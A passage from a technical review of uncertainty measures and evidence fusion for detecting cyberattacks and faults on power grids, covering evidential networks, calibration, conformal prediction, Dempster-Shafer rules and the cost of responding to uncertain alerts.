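On the medical images, this change improved the detection of unfamiliar data, raising the average AUROC from 29.9% to 75.3%, though the method still ranks about one pair in four in the wrong order. The change also gives the method an explicit prior, which is a requirement in the 2023 paper. But the new loss still depends on the share of attacks among similar records and the weight of the penalty, not on the number of records, so the outputs are still not counts of evidence. The team used a penalty weight of 0.5 for photographs and 0.1 for blood cells.

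Zhao tries to tie the evidence to actual training data. The method is for graph neural networks, and each labelled node contributes evidence for its own class to the nodes around it. The contribution at a distance of *d* steps is

exp(−*d*² ÷ 2*σ*²) ÷ (*σ*√(2π))

With *σ* = 1, a labelled node one step away contributes 0.24 and one three steps away contributes 0.004. Training then pulls the network's output towards these totals. In the totals themselves, a node that is farther from all the labelled nodes can never have lower vacuity, as one would want. In tests on six networks of publications, authors and products, vacuity was the best measure for finding nodes from classes absent from training, and dissonance was best for finding misclassified nodes. These results are the most direct support for keeping the two measures separate, but none of the six datasets involves power grids or intrusions.

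Another approach is to train the network with artificially distorted records that represent unfamiliar data. For each class, the network learns to tell real records from distorted ones. Its evidence for a class estimates how much more likely a record is under that class than under the distortion. This gives the evidence a definite meaning, but only relative to the distortion the developers chose.

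### Asking several networks

Older methods leave the network's output alone and train or run it several times. If the versions disagree, the training data did not settle the answer. If they all give 50%, the data themselves are ambiguous. Talpini, Sartori and Savi (2024), in *Enhancing trustworthiness in ML-based network intrusion detection with uncertainty quantification*, set out the usual way to separate the two with entropy, which for two classes is

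*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The entropy of a two-class prediction is 1 bit when the predicted probability is 50% and 0 when the prediction is certain. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction. The average entropy of the individual predictions is the part due to noise in the data, and the total minus this average is the part due to lack of knowledge.

| Ten predictions | Average | Total | Noise in the data | Lack of knowledge |
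|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Five of 1%, five of 99% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

The methods differ in how they produce the versions. An ensemble trains several networks separately from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network, then switches off random parts of it each time it makes a prediction. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution for each of its weights and draws a new set of weights for each run. A random forest already contains many trees, so it needs no extra training.

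Zhao's claim that this split cannot distinguish missing from conflicting evidence, as vacuity and dissonance can, seems too strong. If we treat each draw from the Dirichlet distribution as the prediction of an imaginary network, the knowledge part is 0.28 bits with no evidence and 0.02 bits with 20 units of evidence on each side. The two cases differ, but on a compressed scale that would be hard to explain to an operator.

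A more practical weakness is that networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. In Tang and colleagues' medical test, an ensemble of five ordinary networks averaged 51.7%, close to guessing. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) reports a similar problem on a simulated distribution grid run by AI agents, one of which forecast the load at each bus. Comparing that agent's forecasts with those of five separately trained forecasters flagged only 19% of the agent's own large errors.

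Repeated runs also take more time. Talpini and colleagues ran their Bayesian network ten times per record, which took about 20 microseconds instead of 2. This difference doesn't matter for an alert that a person has to read.

### Calibration

However a model arrives at its probabilities, they should match what happens. A model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives an 80% chance of attack, about 80% are attacks. A common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

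ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ ÷ *n*) × |accuracy in bin *i* − average confidence in bin *i*|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of predictions in bin *i*. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the 600 predictions it makes with 95% confidence, and on 60% of the 400 it makes with 70% confidence. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 7 percentage points.

Like precision, calibration in the laboratory does not carry over to a control room, where attacks are far rarer. If a model is calibrated on data that are half attacks, but only one record in 100,000 in the control room is an attack, an output of 90% corresponds to a true probability of about 0.009%. Engineers can correct the output if they know how common attacks are, but for a power grid they can only guess the rate.

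A perfectly calibrated model may give a probability of 50% both when it has no evidence and when it has a great deal. Calibration therefore complements vacuity and dissonance but cannot replace them.

### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction avoids the question of whether a model's probabilities are right. It uses held-out data to turn any score into a set of labels with a guaranteed error rate. Georgiou, Paphitis and colleagues, in *A Mean Variance Estimation Model for Predicting Total Load Shedding*, describe the usual version, which has four steps:

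1. Train a model on one part of the data.
2. On a separate calibration set of *n* cases, calculate a score for each case that is higher the worse the model did. For a classifier, this can be 1 minus the probability it gave to the true label.
3. Choose an error rate *ε* and sort the scores. Take the one in position (1 − *ε*)(*n* + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff.
4. For a new case, output every label whose score does not exceed the cutoff.

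The set then contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − *ε*, whatever the model, if the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases. Exchangeable means that any order of the cases is equally likely, so the new case's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

Georgiou and colleagues applied the method to a different problem, predicting how much load a simulated grid loses when failures spread. They aimed for 95% coverage and got 95.3%. Their intervals were wider for harder cases, averaging 12% of total load when the grid was lightly loaded and 32% at peak.

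In attack detection, the size of the label set roughly corresponds to the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the cutoff is 0.6, so a label needs a probability of at least 40% to enter the set.

| Probability of normal, fault, attack | Set | Rough parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 6%, 4% | Normal | Clear evidence |
| 5%, 48%, 47% | Fault, attack | Conflicting evidence |
| 34%, 33%, 33% | Empty | Missing evidence |

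The parallel can easily fail. With two labels and a single cutoff, a detector can produce empty sets or two-label sets but not both, because the two probabilities cannot both be above half or both below it. A network that is wrongly confident about unfamiliar data gives a set with one wrong label instead of an empty set. An empty set is more informative when the score measures how far a case lies from known examples of each class.

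Like accuracy, the guarantee is an average over all cases, so a detector can meet it and still miss every attack if attacks are rare. Calibrating each class separately solves this in principle, but it requires examples of real attacks that resemble future ones.

False alarms are a better target because calibrating them takes only normal data. Bahi and Masrur compare the score *s* of a new case with *n* scores from normal operation and calculate

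*p* = (1 + number of normal scores at least as high as *s*) ÷ (*n* + 1)

Raising an alarm whenever *p* is at most 5% gives a false alarm rate of at most 5%, if the new normal cases are exchangeable with the old ones. The smallest possible *p* is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), so a low false alarm rate requires a long recording. To limit false alarms to one a month with a reading every four seconds, a utility would need a full month of normal scores. Even then, exchangeability would hold only approximately, because neighbouring readings resemble each other and summer differs from winter.

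*GridAnchor* checks the claims of AI agents against measurements and the laws of physics. The simulated errors are the agents' own, not the work of an intruder. On steps without injected errors, target false alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% gave actual rates of 1.2%, 5.1% and 10.0%. A chi-squared threshold like the one used in state estimation gave 0.9% for a target of 5%, because it assumes normally distributed noise. Each type of claim had to be calibrated separately, because with one shared calibration the rates for the six types ranged from 0.6% to 26%.

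When a step contained a false claim, the false alarm rate among the correct claims in that step was 16.7%, against a target of 5%. The error disturbs related quantities, so the correct claims no longer resemble those in the calibration set. This hardly matters for the first alarm, since an alarm is justified at that moment anyway, but it makes the faulty source harder to find because operators would see several healthy devices flagged alongside the compromised one.

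### Tests on intrusion data

Talpini and colleagues tested whether uncertainty can be used to detect types of attack absent from the training data. They used two public datasets of network traffic, neither from a power grid, and removed about a third to four fifths of the classes from the training data. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing unknown classes from known ones, averaged over three such splits.

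| Model | ToN-IoT data | CIC-IDS2017 data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 76% | 68% |
| Random forest | 83% | 69% |
| Bayesian network | 88% | 70% |
| Bayesian network with distance correction | 92% | 73% |

The team developed the last model after noticing that simple Bayesian networks can be overconfident far from their training data. It adds uncertainty to any record whose internal signal is farther from the average than those of 99.5% of familiar records. The gain is large on the first dataset but small on the second, where even the best model ranks more than a quarter of pairs wrongly.

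The team also separately examined thresholds that flag fewer than 20% of known records as unknown, which they consider the highest acceptable rate. At one decision a second, that rate would allow 720 false alarms an hour, far too many for a control room.

Uncertainty was more useful for sorting familiar traffic. The researchers let each model abstain on its least certain records and measured accuracy on the rest. For the Bayesian networks and the random forest, accuracy kept rising as the models rejected more records. For ordinary networks, it rose at first and then dropped, because they misclassified some of the records they were most confident about. An operator who trusted only the most confident alerts from an ordinary network would have been misled. As in many of the tests discussed earlier, the team split its data at random between training and testing, so these results probably overstate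 how well all the models perform.

*Preliminary Investigation into Uncertainty-Aware Attack Stage Classification*, a 2025 workshop study by Gaudenzi, Nodari and colleagues, tested evidential networks on a smaller scale. It simulated an intruder who has to find a password on a small network and then use it to reach a target computer. An evidential network estimated which of three stages the attack had reached and reported its vacuity. Its input combined about 30 observations of the network with two signals, one for obtaining the password and one for reaching the target.

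On clean data, vacuity was low for correct answers and higher for wrong ones, as an operator would need. The team then randomly flipped some of the input bits. Noise in the observations raised vacuity, as it should, but noise in the two signals made vacuity so similar for right and wrong answers that it no longer helped to tell them apart.

The conditions were favourable because the training data included records with 40% of their bits flipped, the same kind of noise as in the test. The simulation contained only attacks, so it gives no false alarm rate. Neither this study nor the one by Talpini and colleagues measured dissonance, so they don't show whether it helps with intrusion data.

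The network failed because some corrupted inputs looked like common, genuine ones. For example, two zeros normally mean that the intruder has neither the password nor the target, but corruption can produce the same two zeros, and the network then gave a confident answer. Any detector with several sources of data would have the same problem if the utility filled in zeros for a sensor that sent no data, because the network would receive an ordinary-looking value where evidence is missing. The detector needs a separate input that marks the value as absent.

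## Combining sources that disagree or fall silent

When a circuit breaker opens, readings taken a few seconds apart can't show whether a relay was clearing a short circuit or an intruder sent a command. Network traffic alone may not show this either, because an intruder's command can look just like an operator's. Together, the two sources can often identify the cause. If the relay recorded a surge of current and no command crossed the network, the cause was probably a fault. An attack is more likely if a command arrived without a surge and no operator remembers sending it.

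The two kinds of evidence also cover different stages of an attack. Sahu, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Source Data Fusion for Cyberattack Detection in Power Systems*, point out that an intruder may explore a network for months without disturbing any electrical reading. Later, when the intruder sends false commands or alters measurements, most network features may look normal.

### One shutdown, three causes

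*Evidential Network Modeling for Cyber-Physical System State Inference* (Friedberg, Hong and colleagues, 2017) works through a case with a solar inverter, which converts the direct current from solar panels into alternating current. The inverter shuts down for safety if it receives an instruction to cut its output below 10%. Its electrical readings are the same whoever sent the instruction, so identifying the cause requires other evidence.

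| Cause | Did the controller send the instruction? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human error or software bug | Yes | No sign of intrusion on the controller |
| Intruder on the controller | Yes | Malware or misuse of privileges on the controller |
| Intruder on the network | No | Another computer impersonates the controller |

An attack can also coincide with a real disturbance. *Isolating Signatures of Cyberattacks under Stressed Grid Conditions* (2024) simulates false voltage angles on a 68-bus grid while the grid is still reacting to an event such as a lost generator or a tripped line. The swings after such an event can hide the false readings. A detector that must choose between "fault" and "attack" cannot classify this case correctly, because both are present.

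### Dempster's rule

Dempster–Shafer theory is a method for combining evidence from several sources. Each source divides a total of 1, its "mass", among the possible answers, and may leave some of it on "unknown", meaning that any answer is possible. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses of two sources and adds up the products that support the same answer:

*m*(*A*) = Σ *m*₁(*B*) × *m*₂(*C*) ÷ (1 − *K*), over all pairs where *B* and *C* have exactly *A* in common

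Here *K* is the conflict, the sum of the products for pairs that have nothing in common.

Suppose a network monitor puts 0.9 on attack and 0.1 on unknown, while a physical monitor puts 0.8 on fault and 0.2 on unknown.

| | Physical: fault (0.8) | Physical: unknown (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Network: attack (0.9)** | Conflict, 0.72 | Attack, 0.18 |
| **Network: unknown (0.1)** | Fault, 0.08 | Unknown, 0.02 |

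The rule discards the conflict of 0.72 and divides the other products by the remaining 0.28. The result is about 0.64 for attack, 0.29 for fault and 0.07 for unknown.

These three numbers don't show that the monitors disagree. A single monitor weakly indicating an attack could have produced the same numbers, and an operator would treat that case differently from one in which two monitors give opposite results with near certainty. An alert should therefore report the conflict of 0.72 and name the monitors that disagree. Dissonance measures similar conflict within one model, but it cannot reveal a conflict between two models that are each confident.

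### Zadeh's objection

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, objected that discarding the conflict can lead to absurd conclusions. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* presents his best-known example with simple numbers, which can also describe a substation. One monitor assigns 0.9 to an attack and 0.1 to a broken sensor, while another assigns 0.9 to a fault and 0.1 to a broken sensor. The conflict is 0.99, and the only remaining product is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for a broken sensor. Dempster's rule normalises this to 1, giving 100% belief to an explanation to which each monitor assigned only 0.1.

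*An introduction to DSmT* (2009) shows that the result is the same however small the two masses on a broken sensor are, as long as they are positive. Even if each monitor assigned it only 0.001, the rule would still give a broken sensor a combined mass of 1. This happens because each monitor assigns a mass of exactly zero to the answer the other gives the most mass, which rules that answer out.

One reply is that nobody should use the result without checking the conflict first. Another is to discount each source by moving some of its mass to "unknown" in case it is unreliable. If both monitors are 90% reliable, each one's masses become 0.81 and 0.09, with 0.10 on unknown. Dempster's rule then gives 41% each to attack and fault, 13% to a broken sensor and 5% to unknown. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* rejects discounting as a general cure because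 the rule's basic problem remains when conflict is high. The conflict in this example is still 0.80, although discounting each monitor by 10% removed the absurd result.

Others defend the rule by questioning how Zadeh set up the problem. Haenni replied with a version in which several answers can be true at once. *DSmT* objects that this changes the example, since Zadeh's answers excluded one another. Haenni's version is often more realistic for a power grid, though, because an attack may happen during a storm. If the list of answers includes "attack and fault together", the two monitors in the first example need not conflict. Zadeh also conjectured that some evidence cannot be combined. *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Yen, 2013) answers that this depends on what the masses mean, and gives an interpretation in which the conjecture does not restrict Dempster's rule.

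Several other rules keep the conflict instead of discarding it. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares three of them on Zadeh's example. Applied to the network and physical monitors, they give:

| Rule | Attack | Fault | Unknown | Where the conflict of 0.72 goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.07 | Discarded |
| Smets | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Stays separate, as a sign that the true answer may not be on the list |
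| Yager | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.74 | Added to "unknown" |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Assigned to "attack or fault" |

Yager's rule is cautious, but it makes strong disagreement look like a lack of evidence. Smets's rule and the Dubois and Prade rule suit alerts better because they let an operator see that something is wrong and that the sources disagree about the cause. The choice of rule matters less if the alert also shows each monitor's output.

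### Counting the same evidence twice

Dempster's rule assumes that the sources are independent. If two independent monitors each put 0.9 on attack and 0.1 on unknown, the rule correctly raises attack to 0.99. If both monitors read the same packets, the second adds no evidence, but the rule still gives 0.99.

This error can also hide a disagreement. In the first example, adding a second network monitor that reads the same traffic would raise the combined mass for attack from 0.64 to 0.95 and cut the mass for fault from 0.29 to 0.04. A utility that counted one source twice in this way might believe that a third source had settled the question.

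The "cautious" rule avoids this. If two sources support the same answer and no other, it keeps the stronger support, so 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.9, where Dempster's rule gives 0.99. But it also ignores real confirmation from an independent source. Most monitors in a substation are partly dependent, perhaps because they share a network switch or a clock, so the right value usually lies between the two rules' results.

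### No alert, no data and no experience

Mass on "unknown" can come from a sensor that sends no data, or from working sensors whose readings are unlike any in the model's training data. The alert has to state which one is responsible, because staff can check a silent sensor's power supply and network link, but repairs will not help a model that has not learned to interpret the data.

Silence from a working detector is evidence, though often weak. Friedberg and colleagues calculate its strength from the detector's error rates. In one of their examples, a detector of computer intrusions catches 30% of attacks and falsely flags 5% of normal cases. An alert is right with a probability of 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05), or 86%. Silence is right with a probability of 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70), or 58%. From these probabilities, they assign a mass of 0.72 to "attack" after an alert and 0.16 to "normal" after silence,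 and in each case assign the rest to "unknown".

Both calculations assume that attacks are as common as normal operation, so a utility would have to correct for the rarity of attacks separately.

The combined result can change a great deal if the software misinterprets a source's silence. The table shows the effect on the network monitor's 0.9 for attack.

| State of the second monitor | Its masses | Combined mass for attack | Conflict |
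|---|---|---|---|
| Works well and reports a fault | Fault 0.8, unknown 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Works, but detects few attacks, and raises no alert | Normal 0.16, unknown 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Sends nothing | Unknown 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Sends nothing, and the software records "normal" | Normal 0.8, unknown 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The last row is dangerous, because an intruder could make an attack look less likely just by cutting off a sensor.

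Ignoring every absence of an alert is also a mistake. Friedberg and colleagues tested their system on 60 hand-built combinations of sensor outputs. The full system mostly had detection rates around 80% and false alarm rates below 20%. When they treated "no alert" as no evidence at all, the system recognised none of the controller errors and was biased towards finding attacks. Only four of the scenarios were controller errors, so the exact rates mean little, but the system clearly failed because it gave no weight to the fact that nobody had found malware on the controller, which it needed to distinguish an error from an attack.

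### Two testbed systems from 2021

Early experiments with fusion, which combines network and physical data, had mixed results. Sahu, Mao and colleagues connected an emulated communication network to a simulation of a 2,000-bus grid modelled on Texas. An intruder between the control centre and the substations altered commands and measurements. They trained six kinds of classifier on network features, on physical features and on both together, and averaged the F1 scores over 14 scenarios.

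| Classifier | Network only | Physical only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Random forest | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Support vector classifier | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Neural network | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Bernoulli naive Bayes | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Fusion always beat network data alone but never beat physical data alone. The team attributes this to using measurements only from the affected substations, and expects accuracy to fall with measurements from the whole grid. The physical classifiers therefore had an unrealistic advantage, because their data had already been narrowed to the substations under attack. Fusion did better when the team grouped the data without labels. Its groups matched the real attacks with a score above 0.8 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), compared with at most 0.01 for physical data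 alone.

The physical readings were also not fully independent of the network features, because they came from the contents of the same packets. An intruder who controlled those packets could affect both.

The study's software filled each missing value with a fixed default. For a message's travel time, the default was −1, which no real message could have. For alerts from the detector Snort, it was 0, the same value as "no alert", so missing data could falsely suggest that Snort had found nothing. The team acknowledges that filling gaps can introduce bias and did not try to correct it.

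In a follow-up on the same testbed, *Inter-Domain Fusion for Enhanced Intrusion Detection in Power Systems* (Sahu and Davis, 2021) combined the classifiers' outputs instead of their input data. Its system, IDEA-I, places classifiers at the control centre, the substation's router and the field equipment. It averages each classifier's probability over a window of 5 to 20 seconds, converts the averages into masses and combines them. To reach a decision, it can split the mass on "unknown" equally between "attack" and "no attack", which gives the pignistic score. This score was the most accurate of four in 76 of the 98 combinations of classifier and scenario in the paper's table, although the text gives 78.

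Sahu and Davis compared three ways of combining the masses in a scenario where the intruder had compromised the router and the field equipment, leaving only the control centre's data trustworthy. The disjunctive rule gave the best results. It assigns mass only to answers broad enough to include what every source supports, so if one source supports attack and another supports no attack, the result is "unknown". Dempster's rule and the cautious rule did worse, as one might expect when two of the three sources are unreliable.

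The winning combination, the disjunctive rule followed by the pignistic score, may work much like simple averaging. When two sources assign no mass to "unknown", it gives exactly the average of their attack probabilities, so 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.6. IDEA-I has three sources and a more complicated formula for the masses, but averaging would still have been a natural baseline, and the paper does not report that comparison.

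IDEA-I also fails to give operators the alert they need. It has no category for faults. It records both a single classifier's uncertainty and conflict between classifiers as mass on the empty set, so operators cannot tell the two apart from its output.

### A graph network with fewer substations

More recent work has found a clearer benefit from fusion. In *Cyber-Physical Fusion for GNN-Based Attack Detection in Smart Power Grids*, Sweeten, Elshazly and colleagues (2025) built a graph neural network in which both substations and network routers are nodes. They tested it on simulated grids with 14 and 30 buses against five kinds of attack, including ransomware and false data injection. Combining physical and network data raised detection rates by up to 16% compared with using either alone. Network features were better for detecting ransomware, and physical features for detecting false data.

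The team then connected only the generators and the most critical substations to the monitoring network, so only 11 buses in the larger grid were visible. Detection rates fell by just 1% to 2%. For ransomware in the 14-bus grid, the rate fell from 92.1% to 91.3%.

This is encouraging for a utility that cannot afford sensors everywhere, but it does not show that the detector would still work if it lost data while running. The engineers chose which substations to leave out, kept the most informative ones and trained the model on data with the same gaps. An attacker would choose different substations. Half of the test samples were attacks, and the description of the normal data mentions changing demand but no faults, so the study does not test whether fusion can distinguish an attack from a fault. The paper gives the general detector's lowest false alarm rate on the 30-bus grid as 6.4% in one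 place and 3.2% in another, and both are too high for continuous monitoring.

### When an attacker removes the data

Standard methods fill a gap with an estimate based on the readings that did arrive. They assume either that gaps occur completely at random or that, given the available readings, whether a value is missing does not depend on the value itself. Gaps caused by a worn-out radio link may meet this assumption, but gaps caused by an attacker who blocks the readings that would reveal an attack do not. Suppose a line normally carries 100 megawatts, and an intruder disconnects it and blocks the meters at both ends. Software that fills the gap from past data will report about 100 megawatts, even though the line is carrying no power.

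Elias, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptoNet*, tested this kind of deliberate removal. In simulated grids with 30 to 118 buses, they blocked all measurements from a region containing 10% of the buses and disconnected one line inside it. An ordinary neural network had to identify the disconnected line from voltage readings, with the blocked values replaced by zeros that looked like real readings. Its F1 score was between 89% and 99% with complete data, but fell below 12% in every grid when the region was blocked, and to 0.6% in the largest.

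Their remedy is a two-part model that accounts for missing readings. The team trains the first part on complete data to learn how the grid behaves, then freezes it. The second part receives the readings and a list marking each one as present or absent, and learns to correct the first part's output. With up to 20% of measurements blocked, the F1 score recovered to above 81%. A disconnected line changes flows and voltages elsewhere, so readings from outside the blocked region still contain evidence of the disconnection.

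The test favoured the model in several ways. The disconnected line was always inside the blocked region, in both training and testing, so the location of the missing data revealed which region contained the line. The team also trained a separate second part of the model for each region. They assumed that operators know which data are missing, which is reasonable for blocked messages but not for false or replayed ones, because these leave no gap. Most importantly, the model detects only that a line is disconnected, so it could not distinguish an attack from a storm that brought down a line and a radio mast. Operators would need network evidence to do that.

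Missing data can itself be evidence of an attack. Suppose a link is down 1% of the time in normal operation and 30% of the time during an attack. An outage is then 30 times as likely during an attack, which would add ln 30, or about 3.4, to a CUSUM total. But if a storm also takes down 30% of links, the outage doesn't help distinguish an attack from a storm. A detector that counts lost data as evidence therefore needs to account for weather and planned maintenance, or it will mistake storms for attacks.

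Elias and colleagues' experiment covers only electrical measurements. None of the three studies that fuse network and physical data deliberately removes a source while the detector is running. It is therefore unknown how well such a detector would work in the situation Polish operators faced in December 2025, when their wind and solar farms stopped communicating during an attack.

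## Deciding what to do with an uncertain alert

An operator who learns that network data are missing, or that two monitors disagree, still has to decide how to respond. Waiting gives an intruder more time, but disconnecting equipment that turns out to be healthy can cause the kind of outage the detector was meant to prevent.

### Four possible responses

Suppose an alert gives a 50% chance that an intruder is sending commands to a substation. The operator can respond in four ways.

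| Response | Example | Harm if there is no attack | Harm if there is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alert | Carry on with other work | None | The attack continues |
| Gather more evidence | Telephone the substation, or compare the relay's records with the network logs | A few minutes of staff time | The attack continues during the check |
| Take a reversible precaution | Block remote logins for half an hour | Engineers cannot make remote repairs | The intruder may have another way in |
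| Isolate equipment | Disconnect the RTU from the network, or take a line out of service | Loss of monitoring, control or capacity | The intruder may remain elsewhere in the network |

Disconnecting a healthy RTU leaves the control centre with no readings from the substation and no remote control over it. Protective relays keep working, but someone has to travel there to operate the breakers by hand. State estimation also loses spare readings that help detect errors at neighbouring substations.

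Taking a healthy line out of service can be worse. If three identical parallel lines carry 80 megawatts each and can safely carry 110, removing one leaves the other two with 120 each. Their relays may then disconnect them as well. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which agencies from seven countries wrote, warns that false alarms from AI systems can cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents, and can distract operators and lead them to make further mistakes.

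### When a check is worth its cost

A calculation with invented costs shows how to choose between ignoring an alert, checking it and isolating the equipment. Suppose a missed attack costs 1,000 and a needless isolation costs 100. A check costs 2 in staff time, plus 20 in extra damage if an attack is under way. Isolating the equipment during an attack stops the attack at no further cost.

At a 50% chance of attack, the average costs are:

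- ignoring the alert: 0.5 × 1,000 = 500
- isolating at once: 0.5 × 100 = 50
- a check that always settles the matter: 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 12
- a check that never settles it: 12 + 50 = 62, because the operator then isolates anyway

If a check settles a share *s* of cases, the average loss with checking is 12 + 50 × (1 − *s*). This is less than 50 only if *s* is above 24%. The required share depends strongly on the chance of attack.

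| Chance of attack | Ignore | Isolate | Check that always settles it | Share of cases a check must settle to be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 99.9 | 2.0 | Never worthwhile |
| 1% | 10 | 99 | 2.2 | 22% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 4 | 4.4% |
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| 80% | 800 | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| 90% | 900 | 10 | 20 | Never worthwhile |

With these costs, a perfect check is the cheapest response when the chance of attack is between about 0.2% and 82%. A quick telephone call is worth making even if only one in a hundred such alerts is right, provided staff have time.

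A reversible precaution can make checking safer. Suppose that a perfect check costs 2, and that blocking remote logins costs 5 and cuts the damage from an attack during the check from 20 to 4. At a 50% chance of attack, the expected cost of the check and the precaution together is 2 + 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 9, compared with 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 12 for the check alone. The precaution reduces the damage by 16 if there is an attack, so it lowers the expected cost when the chance of attack is above 5/16, or about 31%.

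Now suppose that half of the alerts with a 50% chance of attack result from missing evidence and half from conflicting evidence. Checks settle 80% of the cases with missing evidence but only 10% of those with conflicting evidence. An operator who cannot tell the two kinds apart should check every alert, at an average cost of 39.5. Telling them apart lowers the average to 36, because the operator can check when evidence is missing (at a cost of 22) and isolate when it conflicts (at a cost of 50).

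The saving is 9%, but it disappears if checks settle 40% of the conflicting cases, because the operator should then check every alert. The kind of uncertainty therefore matters for this choice only if it predicts whether more evidence will help, which researchers need to test.

The opposite of the prediction might even be true. One phone call may settle a conflict between two monitors, whereas a broken radio link may provide no data all night. A useful test would therefore have to consider specific checks as well as whether the operator waits.

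### Whether a calibrated probability is enough

One could argue that operators need only a calibrated probability. If half of all alerts marked 50% are real, ignoring one costs 500 on average and isolating costs 50, whether the model had little evidence (vacuity) or conflicting evidence (dissonance).

This objection is correct for a choice between ignoring and isolating, provided the probability is calibrated separately for each kind of uncertainty. A model might give a probability of 50% to every alert in two equal-sized groups, when 10% of the alerts in one group and 90% in the other are real. The average would be right, but the probability would mislead the operator about both groups. Engineers could fix this by recalibrating the probabilities for each group, and the operator would again need only the probability.

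The objection is weaker when the operator can also run a check, because a check may be more likely to settle one alert than another with the same calibrated probability. However, vacuity may not be the best predictor of which alerts a check will settle. A utility could record how often each check settled past alerts and train a model on those records. A simple fact, such as a network sensor having been silent for ten minutes, might predict the result better than an evidential network's vacuity, which depends partly on how developers set the training penalty.

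A fair experiment would compare three policies: one that uses only a calibrated probability, one that also uses information about which sources are silent, and one that adds vacuity and dissonance to both. The third policy would justify its added complexity only if it reached the right response sooner than the second at the same false alarm rate.

### Tests on sounds and human actions

The most direct evidence that vacuity helps detectors decide early comes from recordings of household sounds. In *SEED*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained an evidential network to recognise ten kinds of sound soon after they began. The network processed audio in 60-millisecond segments and reported a sound only if its belief in the sound exceeded its disbelief and vacuity was below a threshold. They tested it on 1,016 real ten-second recordings.

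| Method | Average delay | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.284 | 68.7% |
| Ordinary network with an entropy limit | 0.312 | 67.9% |
| Evidential network | 0.247 | 67.0% |
| Evidential network with a vacuity limit | 0.252 | 69.1% |
| The same, also waiting for later segments | 0.310 | 72.5% |

The paper gives no unit for the delays. If they are in seconds, which seems likely, the evidential network with a vacuity limit was 32 milliseconds faster than the ordinary network, or about half a segment. The averages cover only correct detections, and a detection slightly before the sound began counts as zero delay.

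The 13.0% improvement in delay and 3.8% improvement in F1 that Zhao and colleagues report as simultaneous came from different versions of their method. The delay figure is from the evidential network without a vacuity limit, which had a lower F1 than the ordinary network, and the F1 figure is from the version that waited for later segments, which was slower than the ordinary network. The version with only a vacuity limit improved both, but by 11% in delay and 0.4 percentage points in F1.

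Raising the limit on vacuity shortened the delay, and F1 was highest at a limit of 0.9. This limit is very loose, because vacuity falls below 0.9 once the network has just 0.22 units of evidence. If all of that evidence favours the sound, the probability of the sound is 55%, so a slightly stricter probability threshold might have worked about as well.

The nearest comparison is the entropy limit, which amounts to a stricter probability threshold when there are two possible answers. It made the ordinary network slower and less accurate. But the team did not try it on the evidential network, so the experiment does not show that vacuity contains information that the probability lacks.

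Zhao's thesis, also from 2022, extends this work to a "multi-label temporal evidential network", which can recognise several overlapping events and combines its outputs over successive segments. It does this in two ways. One method combines the beliefs *b*₁ and *b*₂ from two segments into

*b*₁ + *b*₂ − *b*₁*b*₂

so beliefs of 0.3 and 0.4 become 0.58. It gives recent segments more weight and reports an event once belief exceeds disbelief and vacuity is low enough. The other method averages vacuity over recent segments and reports an event when the average is unusually high, on the assumption that the network becomes less certain when something new begins.

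The thesis compares both methods with an ordinary network on videos of 60 kinds of human action. With segments of 0.75 seconds, the results were:

| Method | Average delay (no unit given) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.227 | 44.6% |
| Combined belief | 0.308 | 73.6% |
| Average vacuity | 0.089 | 53.3% |

Combining beliefs made the network much more accurate but slower. Raising an alarm when vacuity was high reduced the delay and improved accuracy, which is the strongest result in favour of measuring vacuity. This reverses the usual proposal of waiting for uncertainty to fall before raising an alarm. On a power grid, however, a storm or a replacement relay could also raise vacuity and trigger a false alarm. The thesis suggests a 5% significance level for this method, which would mean about 180 false alarms an hour at one decision a second.

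A further experiment on engine sounds separates the effect of evidential training from that of combining segments. Evidential training with a vacuity limit on single segments reduced the delay only from 0.463 to 0.448 and raised F1 from 30.7% to 31.3%. Combining beliefs across segments then reduced the delay to 0.294 and raised F1 to 39.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from accumulating evidence over time. A CUSUM rule can do this with ordinary probabilities, but neither study compared its method with CUSUM.

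Neither study used data from a power grid, and there seems to be no published test of using vacuity to time alarms on one. The closest experiment on intrusions, by Gaudenzi and colleagues, used vacuity to judge whether an answer was likely to be right, not to choose when to raise an alarm. Results for sounds may not carry over to intrusions, because an attacker may deliberately limit the evidence available to the detector.

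### Handing uncertain cases to people

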